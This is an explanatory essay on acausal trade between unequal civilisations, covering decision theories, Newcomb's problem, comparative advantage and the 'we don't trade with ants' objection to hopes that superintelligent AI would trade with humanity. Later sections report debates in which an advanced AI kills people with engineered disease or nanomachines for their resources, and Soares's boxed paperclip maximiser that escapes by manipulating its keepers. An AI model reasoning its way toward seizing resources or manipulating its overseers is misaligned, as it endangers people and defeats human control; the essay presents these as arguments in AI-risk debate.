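# Acausal trade between civilisations of unequal technology, and the "we don't trade with ants" objection

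## What acausal trade is, and what a gap in technology changes

Acausal trade is an exchange in which each party benefits the other because of its reasoning about the other's choice, with no communication or causal influence between them. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Joshua Fox and others wrote a reference entry on it in 2012 for LessWrong, the online forum where much of the discussion developed. *Acausal trade*, a similar entry on the EA Forum, calls it a "speculative" form of cooperation. It is even more doubtful that such a trade could work when one civilisation is far more capable than the other. A common objection is that the stronger civilisation would have no more reason to take part than people have to trade with ants.

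Suppose two civilisations live so far apart that no signal from either will ever reach the other. The foresters want living forests to exist, wherever they are, and the masons want the same for stone monuments. Each has 100 planets to spare. The foresters' planets are dry and rocky, and each can hold either one forest or ten monuments. The masons' planets are wet and short of stone, and each can hold either ten forests or one monument. If each civilisation builds only what it likes, the foresters get 100 forests and the masons get 100 monuments. If each gives half its planets to the other's project, the foresters get 550 forests, with 50 at home and 500 in a region they will never see. The masons likewise get 550 monuments.

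Nothing passes between the foresters and the masons. The foresters build monuments because they have worked out that someone like the masons probably exists, what the masons want, and that the masons are more likely to plant forests if the foresters build monuments. The difficulty is that the foresters end up with 600 forests if they keep all their planets for themselves while the masons plant forests, but only 50 if they build monuments while the masons keep everything, and neither side can sue, retaliate or damage the other's reputation.

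Fox and colleagues give a simpler version on LessWrong, in which one agent values time and the other space, and each may be somewhere rich in what the other wants. They say the agents need not resemble each other or share any goal. An agent need not even know that its partner exists, so long as it can estimate the chance and scale its effort accordingly. The trade does require each party to care about things it will never see. Fox and colleagues find this unremarkable, since people already care about suffering in countries they know nothing about and among people long dead. The gains also need not come from a difference in planets. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points to diminishing returns as another source. A civilisation that has already filled its own region with what it values may gain more from a little of it elsewhere.

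### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

The foresters and masons face a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the one-shot form, the players play once and cannot talk. The idea of acausal trade began as an attempt to find a sound argument for cooperating in the one-shot game.

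The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed an argument he called "superrationality" in columns for *Scientific American*, which he collected in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). In one of his examples, each of twenty strangers may ask for a billion-dollar prize, but an asker gets it only if nobody else asks. A player who expects the other nineteen to reason as she does will see that nobody wins if everyone asks or if nobody does. The best shared rule is for each player to ask with a probability of one in twenty, which gives about a 38% chance that exactly one person asks. Gary Drescher developed the idea in a 2006 book, for agents similar enough that each can infer the other's behaviour from its own. Acausal trade extends it to agents who may have little in common.

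The argument is cleanest when the other player is an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use these payoffs, with the agent's own listed first:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **The agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players are deterministic, they sit in separate rooms, and each knows the other is identical. Three decision theories give advice here.

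Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal consequences. Its adherents treat the copy's choice as fixed, because nothing the agent does can affect what happens in the other room. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of *p*, so the agent and the copy both defect, and each gets 1.

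Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. If it learns that it has cooperated, it also learns that its copy has cooperated, which is worth 2. Learning that it has defected is worth only 1, so it cooperates.

Logical decision theory is a family of views on which an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. The best known is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) developed in *Functional Decision Theory*. Their agent reasons that the same procedure will settle both her choice and her copy's. If it yields "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets 2. If it yields "defect", both defect and she gets 1. She cooperates too, and for a selfish reason, since the argument doesn't require her to care how the copy fares.

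The copy does not have to be exact. If the other player matches the agent's choice 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so Soares and Fallenstein would still cooperate.

A short calculation shows how good the match has to be. Let *G* be what a party gains if the other pays, and *c* what its own payment costs it. Suppose the other pays with probability *a* if this party pays, and with probability *b* if it does not. Paying is worth *aG* − *c* and withholding is worth *bG*, so a party should pay when

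(*a* − *b*) × *G* > *c*.

The difference *a* − *b* is the dependence between the two choices, meaning how much more likely one party is to cooperate if the other cooperates than if it does not. In the table above, *G* is 2 and *c* is 1, so dependence has to exceed one half, which means the choices must match more than 75% of the time. For the foresters, *G* is 500 forests and *c* is 50, so a dependence of just over 0.1 is enough. Doubt about whether the masons exist lowers dependence in proportion, because masons who do not exist plant nothing whatever the foresters do.

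The three theories disagree about how to assess *a* and *b*. A causal decision theorist assesses them by what the agent's act would cause. If two parties have no causal link, *a* always equals *b*, so dependence is zero and no gain, however large, justifies giving anything up.

### Newcomb's problem and the accuracy it requires

Exact copies are rare, so a predictor is a more realistic source of dependence. The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take both, or the opaque box alone. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

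Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the money is already either there or not, and taking both adds $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theorists take one, because doing so is strong evidence that the box contains the money. Functional decision theorists also take one. They argue that a good predictor must contain a working model of the agent's decision procedure, so the procedure produces the same choice now as it did when the prediction was made.

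How accurate must the predictor be before taking one box pays, on either of the non-causal theories? Call the accuracy *q*, the same for both choices. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × *q*. Taking both has an expected value of $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *q*). One box is better when

2,000,000 × *q* > 1,001,000, that is, when *q* > 0.5005.

So taking one box has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The threshold is low because, as before, the dependence, 2*q* − 1, only has to exceed the ratio of the sum given up to the prize, which here is 1,000/1,000,000. David Lewis, who took both boxes himself, showed in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In a trade between unequal civilisations,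 a party can act on a very rough prediction if it stands to gain far more than it gives up, but it needs a stronger link as that gain shrinks.

Evidential and logical decision theorists disagree about correlations that don't come from reasoning. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Under the standard version of evidential decision theory, one should refrain, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Causal and functional decision theorists both smoke. The lesion does not model anybody's choice, and Yudkowsky and Soares base functional decision theory on the difference between this kind of correlation and one that comes from a shared computation. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe will both show 7336 when asked for 6288 + 1048, though no cause connects them, so someone who sees one display can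 infer the other. If both calculators also happen to be pink, repainting one gives no information about the other's colour. Under logical decision theory, the foresters and masons can trade only if their choices are linked in a way that resembles the calculators' shared sum. Evidential decision theorists accept any correlation that remains after accounting for everything the agent already knows, which allows more possible partners, and perhaps some spurious ones.

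Updateless decision theory is one of the logical decision theories. Wei Dai set it out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* in 2009. An agent that follows it acts on whichever policy looked best before the agent learned its own situation. A policy is a complete rule for what the agent would do given anything it might observe. The theory matters most when a party already knows that it is the stronger one.

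### The causal decision theorist's rejection

Many decision theorists think this reasoning is mistaken. Paul Weirich explains their view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. A good decision should produce a good outcome, not just be evidence of one. Cooperating with one's twin is "auspicious but not efficacious". The same is true for the foresters, because they know before they choose that they will have 50 more forests if they keep their planets, whatever the masons have decided.

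The obvious objection is that people who take one box end up rich. Causal decision theorists answer that Newcomb's problem, like some other odd situations, rewards irrationality. They hold this view even when the predictor is certain to be right, since a person who took one box would still have had $1,000 more by taking both. Weirich allows that a sensible person who saw the problem coming would train herself to be the kind of person who takes one box, but he says the act itself would still be irrational.

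Defenders of the non-causal theories have several replies. The best is that the causal decision theorist's argument for defecting relies on outcomes in which one twin cooperates and the other defects, which cannot happen between exact copies. Andrew Critch makes the point with computer programs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). His programs, called FairBots, cooperate if they can find a proof that the opponent will. Two FairBots can run on separate computers, with neither one's output affecting the other's. Yet no opponent can defect while a FairBot cooperates with it, so a player who hopes for that result is hoping for something logically impossible.

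Yudkowsky and Soares also dispute the charge that Newcomb's problem is rigged. The predictor responds only to which decision an agent will make, not to how the agent reaches it, so any agent can collect by predictably taking one box. A game would be rigged if its predictor paid only people who decide by picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would adopt alphabetical decision theory because of such a game.

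A further reply starts from Weirich's concession. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent who follows causal decision theory, and who is about to be copied and set against the copy, would rewrite itself to cooperate if it had the chance. A theory looks defective if following it leads people to abandon it. But this supports acausal trade less than it may seem to, because the rewriting helps, by the standards of causal decision theory, only if it happens before the copying and so affects the copy. Two civilisations that have never had contact have no such earlier moment. The foresters can't cause the masons to forecast them differently by changing their own character, so a consistent causal decision theorist would refuse to trade with the masons even after granting everything Weirich grants.

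There are also objections to logical decision theory, which requires an agent to ask what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an output that it does not give. This is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and call the difficulty technical. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal, took it more seriously in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He argues that anything follows from a false mathematical statement, so by the ordinary rules the supposition proves both that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. He adds that whether functional decision theorists do better depends on how success is measured. Someone already facing the blackmailer does better by paying, and someone who can already see the million does better by taking both boxes.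 He also explains differently why cooperating with a twin seems right. People care about one another, and a causal decision theorist who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will cooperate too. That is true, but it would make the foresters' monuments a gift, whereas trade is supposed to work between parties who have no such feelings.

Schwarz concedes that neither he nor his opponents can prove their judgement from neutral premises, and the field has not settled the matter since. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) still describe the right answer to Newcomb's problem as controversial in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, which aims to show that evidential decision theory fails for other reasons. In their example, a prisoner who fears torture sees a red warning light and can pay a dollar to rig it to always show red. Paying would make the light less informative and his prospects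 look better, but would not change what happens to him. They argue that, under evidential decision theory, he should pay.

Any claim that unequal civilisations could trade acausally therefore depends on the parties acting on some non-causal decision theory, more than on that theory being correct. If the stronger party reasons causally, it will not carry out its side of the trade, even if a non-causal theory is correct.

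### What a gap in technology can mean

When people say that one civilisation is far ahead of another, they may mean any of three advantages, and each affects a different part of the trade.

One is the ability to predict, since the more advanced civilisation may be able to model the other's deliberation in detail while the less advanced can only guess in return. On LessWrong, Fox and colleagues make mutual prediction a requirement. The weaker party's guesses matter because the foresters' reason to build monuments is that the masons are more likely to plant forests if they do. If the masons' planting does not depend at all on what the foresters choose, the foresters should not give up any planets for monuments, however well they can predict the masons.

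Another difference is wealth. Suppose the masons have one planet instead of a hundred. They can offer at most ten forests, so the foresters would never give up more than ten of their own planets in return, and would give up fewer if the link between the two choices is uncertain. Fox and colleagues describe the limit in terms of power, saying the sides must be close enough that the weaker "can do something worthwhile enough for the stronger". But in this example a gap of a hundred to one shrinks the trade without ending it, because the foresters can still get ten forests for fewer than ten of their own planets.

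The remaining advantage is the power to take by force, which changes what the stronger party could get without trading. Suppose the masons again have a hundred wet planets, but the foresters have ships that can reach them and weapons the masons cannot resist. If the foresters seized everything, they would get 1,000 forests on the masons' planets and 100 at home, compared with 550 from an honest trade and 600 from cheating. Unless conquest takes a lot of resources, the masons can offer the foresters nothing they could not take by force.

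These advantages often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but a civilisation can have one without another. It may be a million years ahead in science and own a galaxy, yet have no power over someone in a region its ships and signals can never reach. Whether force matters depends on where the parties are, and discussions tend to confuse different cases here too.

In the simplest case the parties are in contact, meaning that the stronger can physically reach the weaker and its resources. A deal between them is not strictly acausal trade, since they can talk to, threaten and inspect each other. Even a causal decision theorist may have reasons to become predictable here, because the stronger party could base its forecast on an actual examination of the weaker. The stronger party can also use force, so the weaker keeps its property only if the stronger chooses not to take it.

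When the parties are out of contact, neither can use force against the other. Usually the reason is distance: the two regions are so far apart that light from one never reaches the other. Several authors also include separate branches, the histories into which the world divides on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The stronger civilisation may still be richer and better at prediction, but it cannot take the masons' planets, and it will get forests on them only if the masons choose to plant some.

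Third-party payment is a mixture of the two. A stronger party has a weaker one in its power, and someone out of contact rewards the stronger party for sparing the weaker. Suppose the foresters have reached the masons' region and can do as they please there, while a third civilisation, which they can never reach, wants the masons to survive. The third civilisation plants forests in its own region if it predicts that the foresters will leave the masons alone. The trade is between the foresters and the third civilisation, and the masons need not contribute anything. If the foresters leave the masons one of their hundred planets, they give up the ten forests it could have held. The third civilisation therefore has to offer more than ten forests, and more still if the foresters doubt that the offer depends on what they do.

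## Why we don't trade with ants, and whether the reason generalises

The saying about ants comes from arguments about advanced AI. One person suggests that a very powerful AI might trade with people instead of killing them, and another replies, "We don't trade with ants." Spelled out, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The weaker party has nothing the stronger party needs.
2. The stronger party can take whatever the weaker party does have.
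3. So the stronger party has no reason to bargain.

The first premise is mostly about work, and the second is mostly about property. A stronger party can seize land or energy, but it can't seize work that hasn't been done yet. For work, the objector has to claim that the stronger party can do everything itself with no more resources than trading would take. The stronger party has reason to trade only if it wants something that it can't make or seize with fewer resources than it would give in exchange.

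### What ants could sell

In an essay for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Katja Grace (2023) argued that the saying is wrong even about ants. Ants could clean crevices, the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings. They could drive other insects off crops, a job people have given them since about the year 400. They could tunnel under a garden so that nobody has to dig it up to lay a pipe, carry glue to a crack, or check inside a wall for smoke. They could also leave people's houses, which would save people the trouble of killing them. People can get almost none of this by force, which yields at most the ants' lives, some dirt and a few tiny mouthfuls of food.

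Grace also estimates what it would cost to pay an ant colony. An ant eats about 2 mg a day, so a colony of a million eats about 2 kg, which costs around $3 if the colony accepts sugar. She raises this to $5 because the ants would have to earn more than they could by foraging. She estimates their output from meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony strips a 1.5 kg bandicoot in three weeks, it moves about 70 g a day, more than the roughly 50 g of crumbs she imagines on the floor of a small cafeteria. So a colony could keep the floor clean for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person in the United States costs about $35 an hour.

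Grace makes clear that these are guesses, and the margin on this job is thin. At $35 an hour, $5 buys between eight and nine minutes of a cleaner's time, which may be enough to sweep a small floor. But Grace considers cleaning floors one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people. The outside of a skyscraper is much harder for a person to clean than a floor, but probably not much harder for an ant.

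Grace argues that people don't trade with ants, even though each has something to offer the other, because the two can't communicate. People can't tell a colony what they want done or make it understand that they would give something in return. Ants may also lack the necessary concepts, and they may not have the memory or lasting identity to keep a promise for even five minutes. Yet very little communication would be enough for some trade. If people could convey that a plate of honey would appear in the garden once every ant had left the house, both sides would gain.

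Grace concludes that the saying is a poor guide to AI, because an AI could talk to people. She doubts it would matter much if people couldn't grasp most of the concepts of a far more advanced mind, since even a message as crude as "leave and we won't kill you" would be very useful with ants.

Grace does concede that ants can do many things people can't, whereas an AI will probably be able to do everything people can at some point. People would then be less useful to the AI than ants would be to people if ants could talk. She thinks this could take a while, and that people might keep a few niches even after AI becomes very powerful. She also partly accepts that being impossible to talk to is just one way of being useless, in which case the treatment of ants might still show how the powerful treat the useless. She answers that a creature nobody can talk to is probably more useless than one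 that merely lacks skills, since an unskilled creature that understands a request can at least get out of the way.

### Whether talking would be enough

Several readers of the essay replied that communication is not enough for trade. People communicate with dogs and horses, and some animals understand payment, but people own these animals and rarely trade with them. When a dog stars in a film, its trainer collects the fee and the dog gets a biscuit. Beekeepers take the honey at the end of the summer and leave cheap syrup in return, but the bees have no say in the terms.

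An ant colony that agreed to clean the cafeteria would also have to plan the work, judge when the floor was clean enough, and find the bin if the janitor had moved it. Much of what Grace attributes to poor communication may be an inability to think at the required level, and a far more advanced civilisation might find that people have the same limitation. It might also find them untrustworthy. If one worker in a hundred tried to sabotage the job, an employer with any alternative might do better to hire none of them.

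The most damaging reply is that the stronger party may have a more efficient substitute for every service the weaker can offer. Even if ants could talk, keep their word and do useful work, people might breed ants that ate less and asked for less, or build machines that needed even fewer resources. Grace's essay shows that ants could do jobs worth more than their food, but not that they would be the most efficient way to get those jobs done. An advanced AI's alternatives to human labour could also be much better than a person's alternatives to ants. Grace's concession about niches supports this reply. The objector can drop the claim that the weaker party has no skills and argue instead that it will lose every niche.

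Communication also makes threats easier. An ant colony that could understand an offer of honey for leaving a house could also understand a threat of poison. If it believed the threat, it would leave without being given honey, and the householder wouldn't have to use the poison. Grace is right that people can't force ants to work, but that is partly because people can't give ants orders.

A large gap in power doesn't always make extermination a better choice than trade. Suppose mosquitoes could agree to stop biting people in return for a steady supply of stored animal blood. People would do well to accept, because wiping mosquitoes out would be very difficult and could harm the environment. Better technology would make extermination easier, but it would also make the blood easier to supply, so the objector has to explain why extermination would get easier more quickly.

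### Comparative advantage

Economists have a general reason to doubt that being worse at everything leaves a party with nothing to sell. The economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage is that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, so long as it is not better by the same factor at each thing. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates it with two invented countries before arguing that it won't protect people from AI:

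| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| **Freedonia** | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| **Sylvania** | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 18 hours for the hot dogs and 8 for the buns, or 26 in all. Sylvania works 30 hours for the hot dogs and 20 for the buns, or 50 in all.

Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but its lead is bigger in buns. In the time each takes to make one hot dog, a Freedonian could make 2.25 buns and a Sylvanian 1.5. So any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns for a hot dog leaves both countries better off. Suppose they settle on two, and Freedonia exchanges 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia now makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, which takes 16 + 9 = 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five.

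On this reasoning, premise 1 doesn't follow from the stronger party's superiority. Freedonia can make everything it wants, and faster than Sylvania can, but it still gains by buying Sylvania's hot dogs.

The argument from comparative advantage assumes that each side would be left alone if it didn't trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, makes this assumption explicit. In Ricardo's example, England needs 220 hours to produce a unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. Both gain by specialising, and neither will accept terms worse than self-sufficiency. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal instead, he would have reason to divide the work efficiently between the two countries. Whether the Portuguese were better off would depend on what the dictator wanted, because they could no longer refuse. Horses could not refuse either, so they were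 not trading with their owners in Ricardo's sense.

A party that can conquer has to compare trade with conquest. Let *T* be what the stronger party gains from trade, *V* what the weaker party's land and energy would be worth in the stronger party's hands, and *K* the cost of seizing and holding them. The stronger party does better by taking when

*V* − *K* > *T*.

Suppose the trade in hot dogs saves Freedonia one hour a week. Managing Sylvania's fields itself would save Freedonia three hours a week, but the invasion would take 200 hours of work. Conquest would save two hours a week more than trade, so it would make up for the invasion after 100 weeks and be the better choice from then on. If Freedonia also had to spend two and a half hours a week keeping the Sylvanians under control, conquest would save only half an hour a week, and trade would always be better. A patient stronger party can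 accept a large one-time effort, so the need for ongoing work protects the weaker side for longer.

Europeans in North America traded extensively with the native peoples for furs, and Massachusetts at one time accepted wampum, the native peoples' shell beads, as legal currency. Europeans also seized a great deal of land. Yudkowsky comments that the native peoples' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land they lived on. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that a conqueror can sometimes take both the labour and the land, and that a stronger group may respect a weaker one's property at one time and stop later, as their relative strength changes.

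Even if nobody takes anything by force, the gains from trade may not be enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the market price of a person's labour can fall below the cost of feeding them. Yudkowsky notes that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes workers survive whatever their work is worth. According to a commenter on the essay about horses, the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, then recovered to around 6.65 million.

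Another weakness is that the Freedonians gain only because their hours are scarce. An AI that could copy itself, or build another robot wherever it had the energy to run one, would not need Sylvanians to free up its time. An hour of labour would be worth no more to it than the energy its machines used in an hour, so it would have no use for workers who needed more energy than a machine doing the same job. Supervising the weaker party also takes time and effort, which Ricardo's example leaves out. Another commenter asks at what price an adult should let a toddler cook dinner with $77 of ingredients. There may be no such price, because the toddler's help could be worth less than nothing.

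*AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful. It argues that people and AI systems are far from perfect substitutes, so people can specialise, trade and become more productive, and are unlikely to be replaced as horses were. The paper concedes that this argument is plausible and has historical support but can't be proved mathematically. It also relies partly on people owning the AI systems and spending the proceeds on things other people make. That may be a reasonable forecast for an economy people control, but it doesn't apply to a weaker party whose trading partner is owned by nobody.

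### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky wrote his essay against people who say that superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, would leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not give a stranger $77 just because he has $170 billion. Similarly, the superintelligence would get slightly more energy without the gap, and has no reason to leave one unless it wants something that the gap provides.

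Yudkowsky compares trading with a superintelligence for sunlight to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault can buy a biscuit for much less elsewhere, so he has no reason to pay $77 even if it is worth more than that to him. Similarly, people would have to turn their share of sunlight into something the superintelligence values more than what it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. This is the niche problem with energy, rather than labour, as the scarce resource.

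He is explicit that the argument shows only that the size of the Solar System is no protection by itself, and that it leaves open whether a superintelligence might care about people. If it did, it could keep everyone alive on a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough.

The longest exchange under the essay on LessWrong was about what a stronger party loses by taking things by force. Matthew Barnett pointed out that workers trade with billionaires every day, and that countries with almost no army live safely beside much stronger ones. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but it would presumably lose more than it gained. An AI that killed people for their resources would have to overcome their resistance and any laws that protected them, and it would then have a reputation for violence among other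 AIs. These drawbacks only have to outweigh what the AI would gain, which Barnett thinks is very little, since it could find almost perfect substitutes for the same atoms elsewhere.

Barnett's opponents replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could secretly build an engineered disease or swarms of microscopic machines and kill everyone before they could respond, so it would lose almost nothing by attacking. They also thought it would gain more than Barnett allowed. With more energy now, an AI could send out more probes sooner and reach star systems before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

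Both sides are arguing about *V* − *K*, and neither can measure it. Yudkowsky's example helps Barnett here, because if a superintelligence would gain only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income, a tiny cost would deter it. But the cost of killing people could keep falling as AI advances, while living people would still need their sunlight, so a very large gap in technology probably favours taking. The Costa Rica example is reassuring only because occupying a country is expensive even for the United States. Yudkowsky's essay shows that neither comparative advantage nor the size of the Solar System guarantees a trade, but it doesn't show that taking would always be worth the cost. Barnett is right that this needs a separate argument about costs.

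Other commenters thought that a superintelligence might care about people a little, a view they credited to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so it would have been correct to predict that someone so rich would give something to the less fortunate. A sceptic answered that Arnault chooses his own causes, and that humans would be one of a great many candidates for charity. The reply was that humans already exist, so a superintelligence has to decide what happens to them, which isn't true of most possible causes. Such care may be the best hope for a weaker party with nothing to offer in exchange, but it would lead to gifts, so it doesn't answer the objection about ants, which is only that the stronger party has no reason to trade.

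### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

David Hume gave a version of the objection in 1751, in "Of Justice", the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He argues that rules of justice and property exist only because they are useful. Nobody needs property when everyone has more of everything than they could want, and the rules lapse in a shipwreck or a famine because following them no longer keeps anyone alive. Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures living among people but so much weaker, in body and mind, that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He concludes that people would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently but would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. The creatures would have no property, since "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

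Hume hardly needs premise 1, because his creatures may have plenty that people want and he assumes that they must hand it over at once. He also answers Grace's point that people can't take work by force. People can give his creatures orders, as they can't with ants, because the creatures are rational. Hume describes the relation as absolute command on one side and servile obedience on the other. Grace is right that a stronger party able to talk to a weaker one could buy its services, but on Hume's assumptions it wouldn't need to pay.

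The argument is weakest in assuming that the creatures can't resist at all. Hume's own examples show how easily people can be wrong about that. He says that animals are plainly in this situation, and that Europeans, because of their great superiority over the American Indians, were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position towards them and threw off both justice and humanity. In many nations, he adds, men had reduced women to something like slavery. Men acting together were strong enough to keep this up, but women could commonly break up the confederacy by winning over individual men. So the stronger side has to stay united as well as be strong enough to dominate.

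*Hume on Resentment*, a study of the passage, observes that Hume denies that people and the creatures would form a society, yet describes their relations in what seem to be social terms, such as command, obedience, possession and tenure. This matters for the objection because a creature that can obey an order can usually also do so slowly or badly. Anyone who relies on its work has some reason to keep it willing, and to that extent the creature has something to bargain with. Hume can exclude this only by supposing that the creature's resentment never harms its masters, which is easier to believe when they don't depend on its work.

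Contractarians hold that the rules of justice are those that self-interested people would agree to for mutual advantage. On a strict version of this view, it is hard to see what we owe to those who can neither help nor harm us, and many people reject it as an account of morality for that reason. That criticism doesn't affect the ant objection, which is about what a selfish stronger party has reason to do. Hume thinks people would owe the creatures gentle treatment out of compassion, which makes it charity rather than trade, as it would be if a superintelligence were kind to us.

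Hume also discusses people who have no contact with each other. If families join into one society that is "totally disjoined from all others", its rules of justice extend to its borders but no further. Beyond them the rules would be useless, because restraint towards outsiders would bring nothing in return. Hume is assuming that people can benefit from one another only by interacting. A causal decision theorist would accept that assumption, but anyone who accepts acausal trade must reject it.

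### The premises out of contact

Premise 2 is false when the parties are out of contact. Suppose the foresters are a million years ahead of the masons, and light from either region will never reach the other. The foresters can't seize the masons' planets, collect their suns' light or threaten them. *V* is therefore zero, and the only remaining question is whether there is anything to gain from a trade. Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight also stops applying, because the foresters could never have had the energy that the masons use. Premise 2 still holds in third-party payment, where somebody else gives the stronger party its reason to bargain.

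Premise 1 holds up better, though the foresters' technical superiority no longer supports it. The foresters can't reach the masons' region, so they can't put better planters on the masons' planets. Only the masons can plant anything there, and they can plant trees despite being a million years behind. Each tree adds to what the foresters can grow at home. The masons don't have to be good at the work, or keep a niche in an economy that the foresters dominate.

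The masons might still have nothing to offer if the foresters care only about forests in their own region. And if there are many distant civilisations, and some will plant more trees for each monument than the masons will, the foresters may spend everything they are willing to give up on trades with those instead.

Without premise 2, it doesn't follow that the stronger party has no reason to bargain. Yet people wouldn't trade with ants in another galaxy either, for a reason close to the one Grace gives for ants on Earth. A distant colony can't work out that people exist or what they want, and it would behave the same way whatever people did. Dependence is zero, so people have no reason to offer it anything.

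Distance makes Grace's obstacle harder to overcome, because neither side can send the other a message. On Earth, the stronger party could learn the weaker party's language, make a simple offer and correct any misunderstanding. Without contact, the masons have to infer the whole offer themselves. They have to guess one thing that the foresters want, though they need not understand most of what the foresters know, just as Grace's ants would not need to understand people to leave a house.

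The parties to an acausal trade also have to be able to keep to a decision. On LessWrong, Fox and colleagues describe acausal trade as a pair of commitments, in which each party commits to cooperate and has reason to think the other is doing the same. Ants can't make such a commitment or reason about civilisations they will never see, but people can do both. It is much less certain whether people could predict a civilisation a million years ahead of them well enough for their own choice to depend on its choice.

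## When one side can predict the other and is not predicted in return

If the foresters are a million years ahead of the masons, they can probably forecast what the masons will do. That ability alone gives them no reason to trade. As before, each side has a reason to trade only if the other's decision varies with its own.

The planets from the opening example show how strong these links have to be. Suppose the foresters give up *m* planets and the masons give up *n*. The foresters lose *m* forests and gain 10*n* if the masons pay. The masons lose *n* monuments and gain 10*m* if the foresters pay. Let *x* be how much more likely the masons are to pay if the foresters pay, as the foresters assess it, and let *y* be how much more likely the foresters are to pay if the masons pay, as the masons assess it. The two can differ, because each party works from what it knows. The foresters should pay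 if 10*nx* > *m*, and the masons should pay if 10*my* > *n*. Some rate of exchange suits both only if

*x* × *y* > 1/100.

If *y* is 1, because the foresters' choice follows the masons' perfectly, then *x* has to be only a little over 0.01. But the masons would get worse terms. At *x* = 0.02, they would have to give between five and ten planets for every planet the foresters gave. Accurate prediction by the stronger side can partly make up for poor prediction by the weaker, but if either *x* or *y* is zero, no rate of exchange works.

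### The rock that always cooperates

In 2022 Nate Soares illustrated the point with a rock that has the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock cooperates unconditionally. With the payoffs used earlier, a player gets 2 by cooperating with the rock and 3 by defecting. A logical decision theorist defects, because her decision procedure doesn't affect what is written on the rock. For the same reason, she takes both boxes if somebody has filled the opaque one without regard to what she will do.

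Soares argued that agents who follow logical decision theory cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. He was answering people who expected such agents to be friendly, and who hoped that a powerful AI of this kind would leave humanity a few stars out of a general spirit of cooperation.

He allows one exception. Suppose 10% of opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents who would cooperate with them and with a rock. An agent that cooperates with rocks gets 2 from every opponent, while one that exploits them gets 3 from each rock and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1.2. On these payoffs, cooperating with rocks is better as long as they make up less than half of all opponents.

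Soares doubts that the real world is like this. How much each opponent has to offer matters more than how many opponents there are. He thinks few advanced minds would punish anyone for cheating a rock, while a weaker party that released a powerful AI on a guess would be handing over an enormous amount. His doubt is reasonable when the stronger party could gain a large part of the universe by cheating. It is less convincing when the parties are out of contact, because cheating the masons then gets the foresters only whatever forests the masons choose to plant. But the exception also requires the other 90% to predict how an agent would treat a rock.

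### Why a guess is not enough

Soares's main example is a paperclip maximiser, a powerful AI that values only the number of paperclips. Its builders keep it locked in a box and offer to release it if it will give them half the universe afterwards. They seem to have something to trade, because the AI can't make any paperclips until it gets out.

Soares first answers that the AI would get out by manipulating its keepers, and that in practice some careless institution would release it anyway. He then supposes instead that nobody can manipulate the keepers and that they really do decide whether to release it.

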